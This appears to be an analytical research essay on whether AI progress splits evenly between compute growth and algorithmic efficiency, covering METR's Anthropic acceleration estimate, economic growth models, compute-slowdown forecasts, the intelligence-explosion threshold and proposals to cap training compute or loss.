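Labour here includes work by people and by AI systems. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, doubling experiment compute alone speeds it up by 37 per cent, and doubling both doubles the pace. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but the formula reflects the plausible idea that progress needs both labour to produce ideas and compute to test them.

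### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on what experiment compute contributes comes from a dispute about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work by a small team, which interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

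They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

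Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that training compute and software had each contributed half of the earlier progress, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If the rate of progress then doubled while compute's contribution stayed the same, software's share would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. If the rate rose by a factor of 1.4 instead, software's share would rise to 64 per cent.

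METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in software improvement to AI assistance. It thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but not experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas ready to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much computing power. If it does, progress in Greenblatt's model speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 per cent of this speed-up and experiment compute for 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in these proportions attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to experiment compute, with the remaining 20 per cent due to everything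 else.

Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Tadepalli quotes one Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR foresaw no serious shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, but Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can keep buying more.

His argument has a large gap because he infers the growth in experiment compute from the company's incentives instead of measuring it. He assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, which he admits is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add less compute, and AI's share of the credit is larger. By his calculation, that share would reach METR's 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic might also have been slow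 to move its chips, but that would justify the 80 per cent only if it had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which he finds hard to believe.

Figures for total spending can't settle the matter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That could fund much larger experiments, but the total does not show how much went to them. Even rapid growth in experiment compute might not speed up progress. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need much more compute each year just to keep its old pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs disclose how they allocate their compute, which would help outsiders test Tadepalli's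 account.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Growth accounting counts the farmer's new tractor as capital, even though the farmer bought it with the extra income from better seed. Tadepalli's split likewise credits experiment compute with whatever it adds. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the productivity gain. In that sense, METR could be right to credit AI with most of the acceleration, even if Tadepalli's figures are also right.

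The same choice affects the parity hypothesis. Suppose training compute and software each account for half of progress, Greenblatt's exponents hold, and labour and experiment compute grow at the same rate. Experiment compute then accounts for 45 per cent of software's half. Counting it as a resource changes the split from 50/50 to about 72/28. The remaining 28 per cent comes from the labour of researchers and AI systems, which labs also pay for.

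## Why might the split come out even?

Erdil's explanation of parity starts with the growth of labs' budgets, which pay for researchers and experiments as well as the chips that train their models. In his model, a steadily growing budget makes both resources and efficiency improve at steady rates. But the two contribute equally only if the returns to investing in them are equal, and the model gives no reason why they should be.

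### A steadily growing budget

Performance in the model is a product of factors, as effective compute is, so the growth rates of the factors add up.

For the growth of each factor F, Erdil borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

g(F) = θ × F^(−β) × I^λ

Here I is the investment going into the factor and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra investment speeds up progress. Doubling investment doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as F rises. If β is 1, the same investment produces half the growth rate once F has doubled.

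Jones wanted to explain why far more research had not led to faster growth. In a working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate that American research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while TFP growth fell by nearly half. The published version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), adds that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

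Now suppose that investment in every factor grows at the same rate g, and that each factor has settled into steady exponential growth. Then g(F) is constant, so the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too. The term I^λ grows at the rate λ × g, while F^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g(F). They cancel only if:

β × g(F) = λ × g

g(F) = (λ/β) × g = r × g

The ratio λ/β is the returns to investment, r. Since every factor grows at r times the same g, the share of progress due to resources is:

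r(resources) / (r(resources) + r(efficiency))

A hypothetical lab doubles its budgets for resources and efficiency every year. For resources, λ and β are both 1, so r is 1 and resources double each year. For efficiency, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5 and efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year. Performance therefore rises 5.7-fold a year, with 40 per cent of the growth coming from resources and 60 per cent from efficiency. Doubling the efficiency budget would by itself speed up efficiency growth by 52 per cent, but the 2.8-fold rise in efficiency makes further gains harder, which exactly cancels the speed-up.

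Growth takes time to settle at a steady rate. If efficiency in this example is growing slightly faster or slower than that rate, the gap halves in about 20 months. In a national economy where research grows by 5 per cent a year and λ is 1, halving the gap takes about 14 years. The model therefore suits a fast-growing AI lab better than a country in the middle of an economic transformation.

### Where equality comes from

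The model produces a 50/50 split if and only if r is the same for resources and efficiency. Explaining the even split therefore requires explaining why the returns are equal. This is some progress, because returns are easier to study one field at a time, but it isn't yet an explanation.

Erdil also assumes that investors divide the budget to make performance grow as fast as possible at every moment, and uses this to show that spending on each factor must grow at the same rate. But spending on each factor grows at the same rate under any fixed division of the budget, so the split would be the same even if a lab divided its money badly. If the lab in the example spends 90 per cent of its money on resources instead of 50, it ends up with 1.8 times the resources and about an eleventh of the efficiency. Its performance falls to about a sixth of what it was, but resources still double every year,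 efficiency still rises 2.8-fold, and the split is still 40/60.

Under the model, the split should stay constant as long as both budgets grow at the same steady rate, even if the returns are unequal. In image recognition, the algorithms' share fell by about half over the decade, so on this model growth had not reached a steady rate.

### Returns in the American economy

Erdil's main test of the model compares capital with TFP in the United States. Twice the investment adds twice as many machines, however many there are already, so λ and β are both 1, and r is 1 for the capital stock itself. But output rises by only about 0.3 per cent when capital rises by one per cent, so r for capital's contribution to output is about 0.3. If the split is even, r for TFP should also be about 0.3.

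Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the American economy, assuming λ is 1, which makes r 0.32. *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, gets similar values of r from the same data. TFP grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27. A fuller statistical model gives 0.25.

Erdil counts the close match in the model's favour. But the prediction of 0.3 assumes an even split, and growth in American output per worker is not evenly split. With a capital share of 0.3, capital accounts for 30 per cent of steady growth and TFP for 70 per cent.

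In the model, equal returns produce equal shares only if investment in both factors grows at the same rate, and in the United States it did not. If TFP grows by 1.41 per cent a year in a steadily growing economy, output per worker and capital per worker both grow by about 2 per cent. Capital then contributes 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 percentage points, and TFP contributes 1.41. Research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, more than two and a half times as fast as capital per worker. If capital per worker had also grown at that rate, it would have contributed 1.5 points, and the split would have been 52 per cent capital and 48 per cent TFP.

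Capital can't grow at that pace for long, because a country builds its machines out of its own output. Research could, because it began as a small part of the economy. Research effort also counts in total, while capital counts per worker, because every worker can use the same new idea at once but they can't all use the same lathe.

Having research and capital grow together does not by itself make the split even. An appendix to *Estimating Idea Production* models an economy that funds both from its output, with no growth in the workforce. Steady exponential growth is possible only if r for TFP and the capital share sum to exactly 1, so an even split requires both to be one half. With a capital share of 0.3, r must be 0.7, and the split is again 30/70. If both were 0.3, growth would gradually slow down.

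*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses a model in which research needs both people and equipment and the population keeps growing. The paper takes most of its parameters from earlier studies. With those values and population growth of one per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.25 per cent a year if a one per cent rise in research equipment speeds up the flow of ideas by 0.1 per cent, and by 2 per cent a year if it speeds up the flow by 0.2 per cent. The returns to research can change how fast an economy grows without changing how that growth is split between capital and TFP, because capital per worker always ends up growing as fast as output per worker.

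This does not explain Erdil's actual examples, China and India. They were not in steady growth, and they could adopt methods that other countries had already paid to invent, so their TFP growth may not have depended much on their own research budgets.

### How good is the estimate of 0.3?

The American figure is also weaker evidence than its precision suggests. TFP and research effort both rose steadily for decades, with a correlation of 0.974. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, this makes 67 years of data about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent years would be. The survey could not rule out a λ of zero, meaning that research effort had no effect on TFP. The data fix r fairly well, at 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06, but only if research does affect TFP, which has to be established on other grounds.

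Research effort is hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research, software, books, films and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. According to the survey, a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015.

Other fields give very different returns. The estimates of β in Bloom and colleagues' working paper imply an r of about 5 for the density of computer chips, 0.9 for the sales of American companies, and between 0.14 and 0.22 for corn yields. This 36-fold range seems to contradict Erdil's suggestion that the returns to efficiency tend to be of order one.

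These figures aren't really comparable, though, because r depends on the unit. Measuring chips by the square root of their density, for example, would give an r of 2.5 instead of 5 from the same historical data. Within the model, the right unit is the factor's effect on performance, which is why capital's r is 0.3 and not 1. There is no such common unit for comparing a doubling of corn yields with a doubling of transistors, so a list of returns from unrelated fields can't support or refute parity.

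### Returns to software research

This problem does not arise in AI, because doubling software efficiency has the same effect on effective compute as doubling compute. If spending on compute accumulates as capital does, compute's r is 1, and an even split requires software's r to be about 1 as well. Erdil cited an estimate of about 2.5 for computer vision from an earlier report by Davidson. At that value, software would account for 71 per cent of the progress.

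Later estimates are mostly lower. The table converts them into the share that the model predicts for efficiency when r for resources is 1, and sets this beside the shares measured in earlier sections. Most come from *Estimating Idea Production*. Those for language models come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with the interval as given by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

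| Field and measure of research | r for efficiency (90% interval) | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, authors of papers | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 59% | 42% to 49% |
| Language models, papers | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.2) | 66% | 35% to 74% |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | about 1 | 49% | 35% to 74% |
| Linear programming, authors | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) | 52% | 42% |
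| Stockfish, tests of new versions | 0.8 (about 0.6 to 1.1) | 45% | 63% |
| SAT solvers, authors | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) | 78% | 50% to 55% |

For computer vision, the interval for r gives a predicted share of 45 to 71 per cent. The measured split between algorithms and compute falls just inside that range, so the data are consistent with the model but give it little support.

The figure for OpenAI fits parity best. Ho and Whitfill estimate that each year from late 2022, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, its staff 2.3-fold and its software efficiency threefold. They weight research input as two-thirds compute and one-third staff. In natural logarithms, efficiency grew by 1.1 a year and research input by 1.15, so r, their ratio, is 0.96.

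This test is not fully independent of the split, because both depend on the growth of efficiency. An estimate of this kind divides that growth by the growth of research input. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in 2026, r would be 2 and software's measured share would also rise. The only new information in r is how fast research input grew. An r near 1 means that efficiency grew about as fast as research input. If resources also grew at that rate, the split is even.

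The estimate for SAT solvers is circular in a more obvious way. The survey had no direct measurement of how fast the solvers improved. Based on the finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, it assumed that better algorithms had doubled the solvers' speed every two years, the same rate as for computer chips. Its estimate of 3.5 for r therefore depends on assuming an even split.

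An r that high is compatible with an even split because the people who write SAT solvers don't pay for progress in chips. Erdil's exception for niche fields covers the last three rows of the table, including computer chess, one of the three examples the model was supposed to explain. If hardware and software contributed equally to progress in chess, equal returns to a shared budget can't be the reason.

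The estimates also depend on the method used. Stockfish has the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests that developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, about three times the value from the full statistical model. The predicted share for software would be 71 per cent using division and 45 per cent using the model.

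The survey had only one average rate of improvement for each AI field, so its results depend on its starting assumptions and on which researchers it counts. Ho and Whitfill mention that language models rely on residual connections, which came from computer vision research, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people who contributed. If the uncounted fields grew more slowly than the counted one, the true research input also grew more slowly, and r is higher than estimated.

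Chan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, and some methods save more compute at larger scales, so the estimates may count gains from bigger computers as gains from research. Without that growth, r would be lower.

### How spending should divide

Although the shares of progress don't depend on investors choosing well, the shares of spending do. This gives the model a test that does not rely on r alone. In Erdil's version, an extra pound must speed up progress equally wherever it goes, so for every factor the quantity λ × g(F) / I has the same value. Since g(F) is proportional to λ/β, spending on each factor must be proportional to:

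λ² / β

In the invented lab, this is 1 for resources and 0.9 for efficiency, so 53 per cent of the money should go on resources, even though they produce only 40 per cent of the progress.

That rule maximises growth now without accounting for how today's improvements make later ones harder. An investor who cared only about the eventual level of performance would divide the money in proportion to λ/β, which is also how progress is divided. The lab would then spend 40 per cent on resources.

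Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If all of this went into efficiency and r is 1 for both factors, a far-sighted company would have spent the same amount, $1.7 billion, on its final training runs. A short-sighted company with a λ of 0.5 in software research would have spent twice as much, $3.4 billion. Spending far outside this range would suggest that the returns are unequal or that the company does not divide its budget as in the model.

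One obstacle is that nobody knows the value of λ. *Estimating Idea Production* gives a median estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.3 to 6. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. The spending rule would also fail if λ were above 1 for both factors, because each extra pound spent on a factor would speed up progress more than the last, and the fastest growth at any moment would come from putting the whole budget into one factor.

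The model also assumes that a pound always buys the same amount of research, so the LessWrong reviewer who said it neglected costs had a point. If a lab triples both budgets every year but researchers' pay rises by half each year, its research only doubles. With equal returns of 1, efficiency's share would fall from 50 to 39 per cent. Cheaper chips would also lower efficiency's share, because each pound of the resource budget would buy more computing.

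### Bottlenecks

Perhaps resources and efficiency each need the other, so neglecting either one limits progress until investors turn to it. If a bakery needs one oven for every baker, extra ovens are useless without more bakers. The owner has to add both at the same rate, however hard bakers are to find. If AI progress worked like this, resources and efficiency would grow at the same rate even if the returns on investing in them differed.

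But within the accounts, neither resources nor efficiency can become a bottleneck for the other, because doubling efficiency is by definition worth exactly as much as doubling resources.

A bottleneck could still arise inside research. If new researchers are of little use without computing power for their experiments, research input can grow only about as fast as the lab's compute. That would produce the common growth rate that the model requires and the American economy lacks. The split would be even only if the returns were also equal.

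The evidence for such a bottleneck is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily researchers can replace compute in AI research. According to Ho and Whitfill's summary, the two look like substitutes if experiments of any size will do, but like strong complements, with neither much use alone, if useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs. In the second case, growth in compute helps research less than it seems to, because useful experiments grow along with training runs. If training runs become ten times larger, a lab with ten times the compute can run no more useful experiments than before.

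### Chance and a generous standard

There may be no real pattern to explain. Three near-even splits would be unlikely if shares were scattered at random, but the splits for China and computer chess are much less certain than Erdil's figures suggest. Shapley values can also pull shares towards half, and researchers tend to study fields where the algorithms improved.

Much of the rest of the explanation is that "comparable" is defined broadly. If r for resources is 1, any r for efficiency between one-third and 3 gives a split between 75/25 and 25/75. One efficiency return can therefore be nine times another and both will still count as comparable to the return on resources. All the central estimates in the table fall within this range except the one for SAT solvers, which assumed parity to begin with. The two contributions will usually be comparable as long as returns are rarely tiny or enormous.

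A split between 40/60 and 60/40 is a stricter standard because it requires r for efficiency to be between 0.67 and 1.5. The estimates for computer vision, linear programming, Stockfish and OpenAI fall within this range, but the intervals for computer vision and linear programming extend beyond it, and the Stockfish estimate would fall outside it if calculated by simply dividing the growth rates.

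## What would an even split imply for AI forecasts?

If compute stopped growing, AI progress could slow by half or nearly stop, depending on whether efficiency kept improving, and an even split doesn't show whether it would. An even split also doesn't show whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own improvement, because the returns it implies are exactly at the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

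### If compute growth slows

Suppose compute and efficiency each account for half of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale. If the two are independent, stopping compute growth would halve the rate of progress, and halving compute growth would cut it by a quarter.

But labs also need compute for experiments, so slower compute growth can slow efficiency gains too. If compute is the only thing that limits research, efficiency growth falls in proportion. The table gives the long-run rate of progress as a percentage of the old rate:

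| What efficiency gains depend on | Compute growth halves | Compute growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that compute can buy | 75% | 50% |
| Labour and experiment compute | 64% | 28% |
| Experiment compute alone | 50% | 0% |

The middle row uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that labour and experiment compute used to grow at the same rate, and that labour still grows at that rate. With a fixed amount of compute, each improvement would take longer to find than the one before, so the zero doesn't mean that progress stops overnight.

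Until the slowdown, half of the progress comes from compute and half from efficiency in all three rows. Very different causes could have produced this split while compute and efficiency grew together, so the split alone is not enough to predict how a change in compute growth would affect progress. To tell the rows apart, researchers would need to see compute growth change while other influences stayed the same.

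A forecaster could instead assume that the split will always be even. Efficiency growth would then have to halve whenever compute growth halved, as in the bottom row, but the accounts don't require this.

### A forecast of longer tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adopts the assumption in the bottom row. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

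In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. If ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by one per cent, then:

g(horizon) = ε × [g(training compute) + g(efficiency)]

They use Jones's equation for efficiency, with experiment compute as the only input, so efficiency eventually grows at r times the rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, this becomes:

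g(horizon) = ε × (1 + r) × g(compute)

Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at fairly steady rates, so ε × (1 + r) must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The split between compute and efficiency affects only the value of that constant, which one can calculate from past growth, so a 50/50 split would give the same forecast as an 80/20 split.

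To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same methods, so their differences come mostly from compute. They estimated ε at 0.45, so doubling compute lengthens the horizon by about 37 per cent. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales but flattened somewhat for the largest models.

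Their figures also imply a nearly even split. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. At this value of ε, that requires effective compute to grow 14-fold a year. They attribute 3.5-fold to software, which leaves about 3.9-fold for training compute, a split of 48 to 52. The 95 per cent interval for software runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80 per cent seven years later than on that trend.

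Harder milestones slip further because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one expected at the start of 2032 would slip by four. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen these delays. When the researchers allowed for the flattening they had seen, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

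Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing by 60 per cent a year, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But the model leaves out research by AI systems, and its forecast applies only while compute, not labour, is the main limit on research.

That condition looks weaker after 2026. METR attributes most of the twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, not to faster growth in training compute. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also surged, part of the acceleration still fits the model.

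Faster progress would also shorten the forecast delays. If horizons grew twice as fast from the start of 2026, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would arrive in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown began. This is only an illustration, since METR's estimate concerns one company and doesn't measure time horizons.

### The threshold for automated research

The other forecast is about what happens when AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Better software would then let the same chips run more of these systems, which could improve the software further. But each improvement takes more work as the easy ones run out. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

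Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months, and the third takes four and a half months. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and progress keeps accelerating. The dividing line is twice as many papers each time, which keeps every doubling at two months.

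Jones's equation gives the same threshold. Efficiency E grows at a rate proportional to I^λ / E^β, where I is research input. If hardware is fixed and AI does all the research, I is proportional to E, so:

g(E) ∝ E^(λ − β)

Efficiency growth accelerates if r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

In Erdil's model, r for compute is 1, so an exactly even split means that r for software is 1 too, right at the threshold. A small departure from parity would therefore change the forecast completely. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast:

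| Software's past share | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency gain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 41% longer | 36-fold |
| 50% | 1 | The same | 4,096-fold |
| 60% | 1.5 | 21% shorter | No limit in the model, which reaches infinity in about five months |

All three shares would count as roughly even. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth in the last row, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

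Fully automating AI research would probably also end the even split. Suppose hardware keeps growing and r is 0.7. While research input grows only as fast as compute, software accounts for 41 per cent of progress. Once AI does all the research, each gain in efficiency also adds to research input, and software's share rises to 70 per cent. Under full automation, software's share in steady growth would equal r for any r below 1.

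### Would software progress accelerate?

Forethought argued in 2025 that it plausibly would. It started from estimates of r for computer vision and other fields, most of which are above 1. These estimates mainly measure training efficiency, so they leave out some of the gains from post-training and from running models faster. They also miss much of the value of new abilities. Forethought judged that each omission might double r, and put the historical value of r at roughly 1 to 4.

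However, compute was growing throughout that history. With fixed hardware, researchers could not keep running more experiments or make the easy improvements that become available at each new scale. Forethought therefore lowered its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that still includes the threshold.

It also gave reasons why a shortage of compute might not stop the acceleration. More efficient software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. AI researchers could design experiments better, catch errors before wasting a run and stop each run once the result is clear. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

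Another obstacle to an acceleration is that a new model can take months to train. Forethought replied that labs could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run with 10 times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Forethought expected training time to delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho made two corrections, one that raises r and one that lowers it. His guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year would raise r to about 2 on the OpenAI figures. But some of that improvement came from using scale-dependent innovations in bigger training runs. That part would stop if training compute stopped growing, so the relevant r is lower.

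A rough calculation suggests that the corrections could cancel. If half of the growth in efficiency depended on growing compute, as Forethought suggests in its notes, removing that half would lower r from 2 back to 1. The estimate of one half comes from experiments on very small models and covers a long period, so the correction for recent progress could be much smaller.

Ho concluded that a self-accelerating explosion in software was less likely than he had previously thought. He considered three ways AI researchers might get around the compute bottleneck. They might find a few methods that work far better at today's scale, or many small improvements that work at any scale. They might also improve the data, for instance by building better tasks for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale. He suspected that large gains of the first two kinds are hard to find, because people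 would otherwise have found them already, but accepted that vastly more capable researchers might find them. He still put the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15 per cent.

The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that AI can already speed up software research, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the company's compute was growing at the same time and people still did part of the work. The disagreement is about what would happen with no growth in hardware, which no leading lab has tried.

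### Limits on training compute

Some laws and policy proposals use training compute to decide which AI models need scrutiny, and a stricter rule could cap it. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, as outside estimates suggest, a cap that stopped this growth would directly remove 57 per cent of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, but 39 per cent if it improves tenfold. Over three years, the effective compute of a model trained at the cap would still grow 27-fold in the slower case and 1,000-fold in the faster one. If most progress now comes from algorithms, as Kaplan says, the cap would not stop most of it.

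A cap on training runs would also constrain labs less than the general slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied, because a lab could move the chips it no longer needed for training to experiments. Efficiency might then improve faster than before.

Post-training makes the problem worse. In an essay on GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods developed around September 2024 let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a lab that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now cut pretraining to $20 million without spending more on post-training.

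A joint essay by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind lists other gaps. The usual compute count leaves out the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model, or the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It also misses tools such as web search, which make a finished model more capable. If better pretraining algorithms were the only problem, regulators could update their thresholds from time to time. The essay still supports using compute as a first filter, because developers allocate it before training begins and auditors can check it afterwards. It recommends combining compute thresholds with direct tests of capability, or regulating whole companies or particular uses of AI.

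### Limits on loss and capability

In late 2026 the debate turned to "pacing", which *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes as choosing how fast AI development proceeds instead of halting it. Leicht adds that there is no agreement yet on how to do it.

Pachocki proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to exceed a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects major new abilities when loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68 to 0.70.

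Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss applies whether a lab reaches it with more chips or with better pretraining methods. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers limiting loss to limiting compute for this reason. But a lab with better methods could reach the permitted loss with less compute and use the compute it saved for reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised the same concern about incentives.

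Ivanov infers from his comparison of open models at fixed loss that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The slowdown could be smaller if labs responded by putting more effort into post-training.

Loss is also awkward to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any shared limit. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the absurd example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, so the limit would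 never apply. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude, but think subtler ones might get through.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss but worry that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies weren't allowed to use in full until the limit ended. If efficiency improved tenfold a year during a two-year limit, a company could increase its effective compute 100-fold as soon as the limit was lifted, even with no extra chips. A thief or leaker could also pass the methods to a company that had never accepted the limit. Larsen and colleagues therefore suggest restricting research on pretraining algorithms as well.

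Capping overall capability would cover post-training too, but it would let even more unused progress build up, because post-training improvements would also be held back.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, by Westover and Sheffield (2026), instead proposes limiting all the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities. The limit would include experiments as well as training runs, so it would slow efficiency gains along with resource growth. In the earlier example with Greenblatt's exponents, it would cover about 72 per cent of progress instead of 50. The proposal treats work that needs little compute as negligible, which would become a serious gap if AI researchers learned to make large improvements with small experiments.

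Forethought suggested that companies measure the pace of software progress, report it to trusted outsiders and agree not to exceed some threshold, such as five times the recent rate, without stronger security and outside oversight. Anthropic has since proposed publishing how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee those systems. Such figures could give an early sign that efficiency gains were speeding up while growth in training compute was not.
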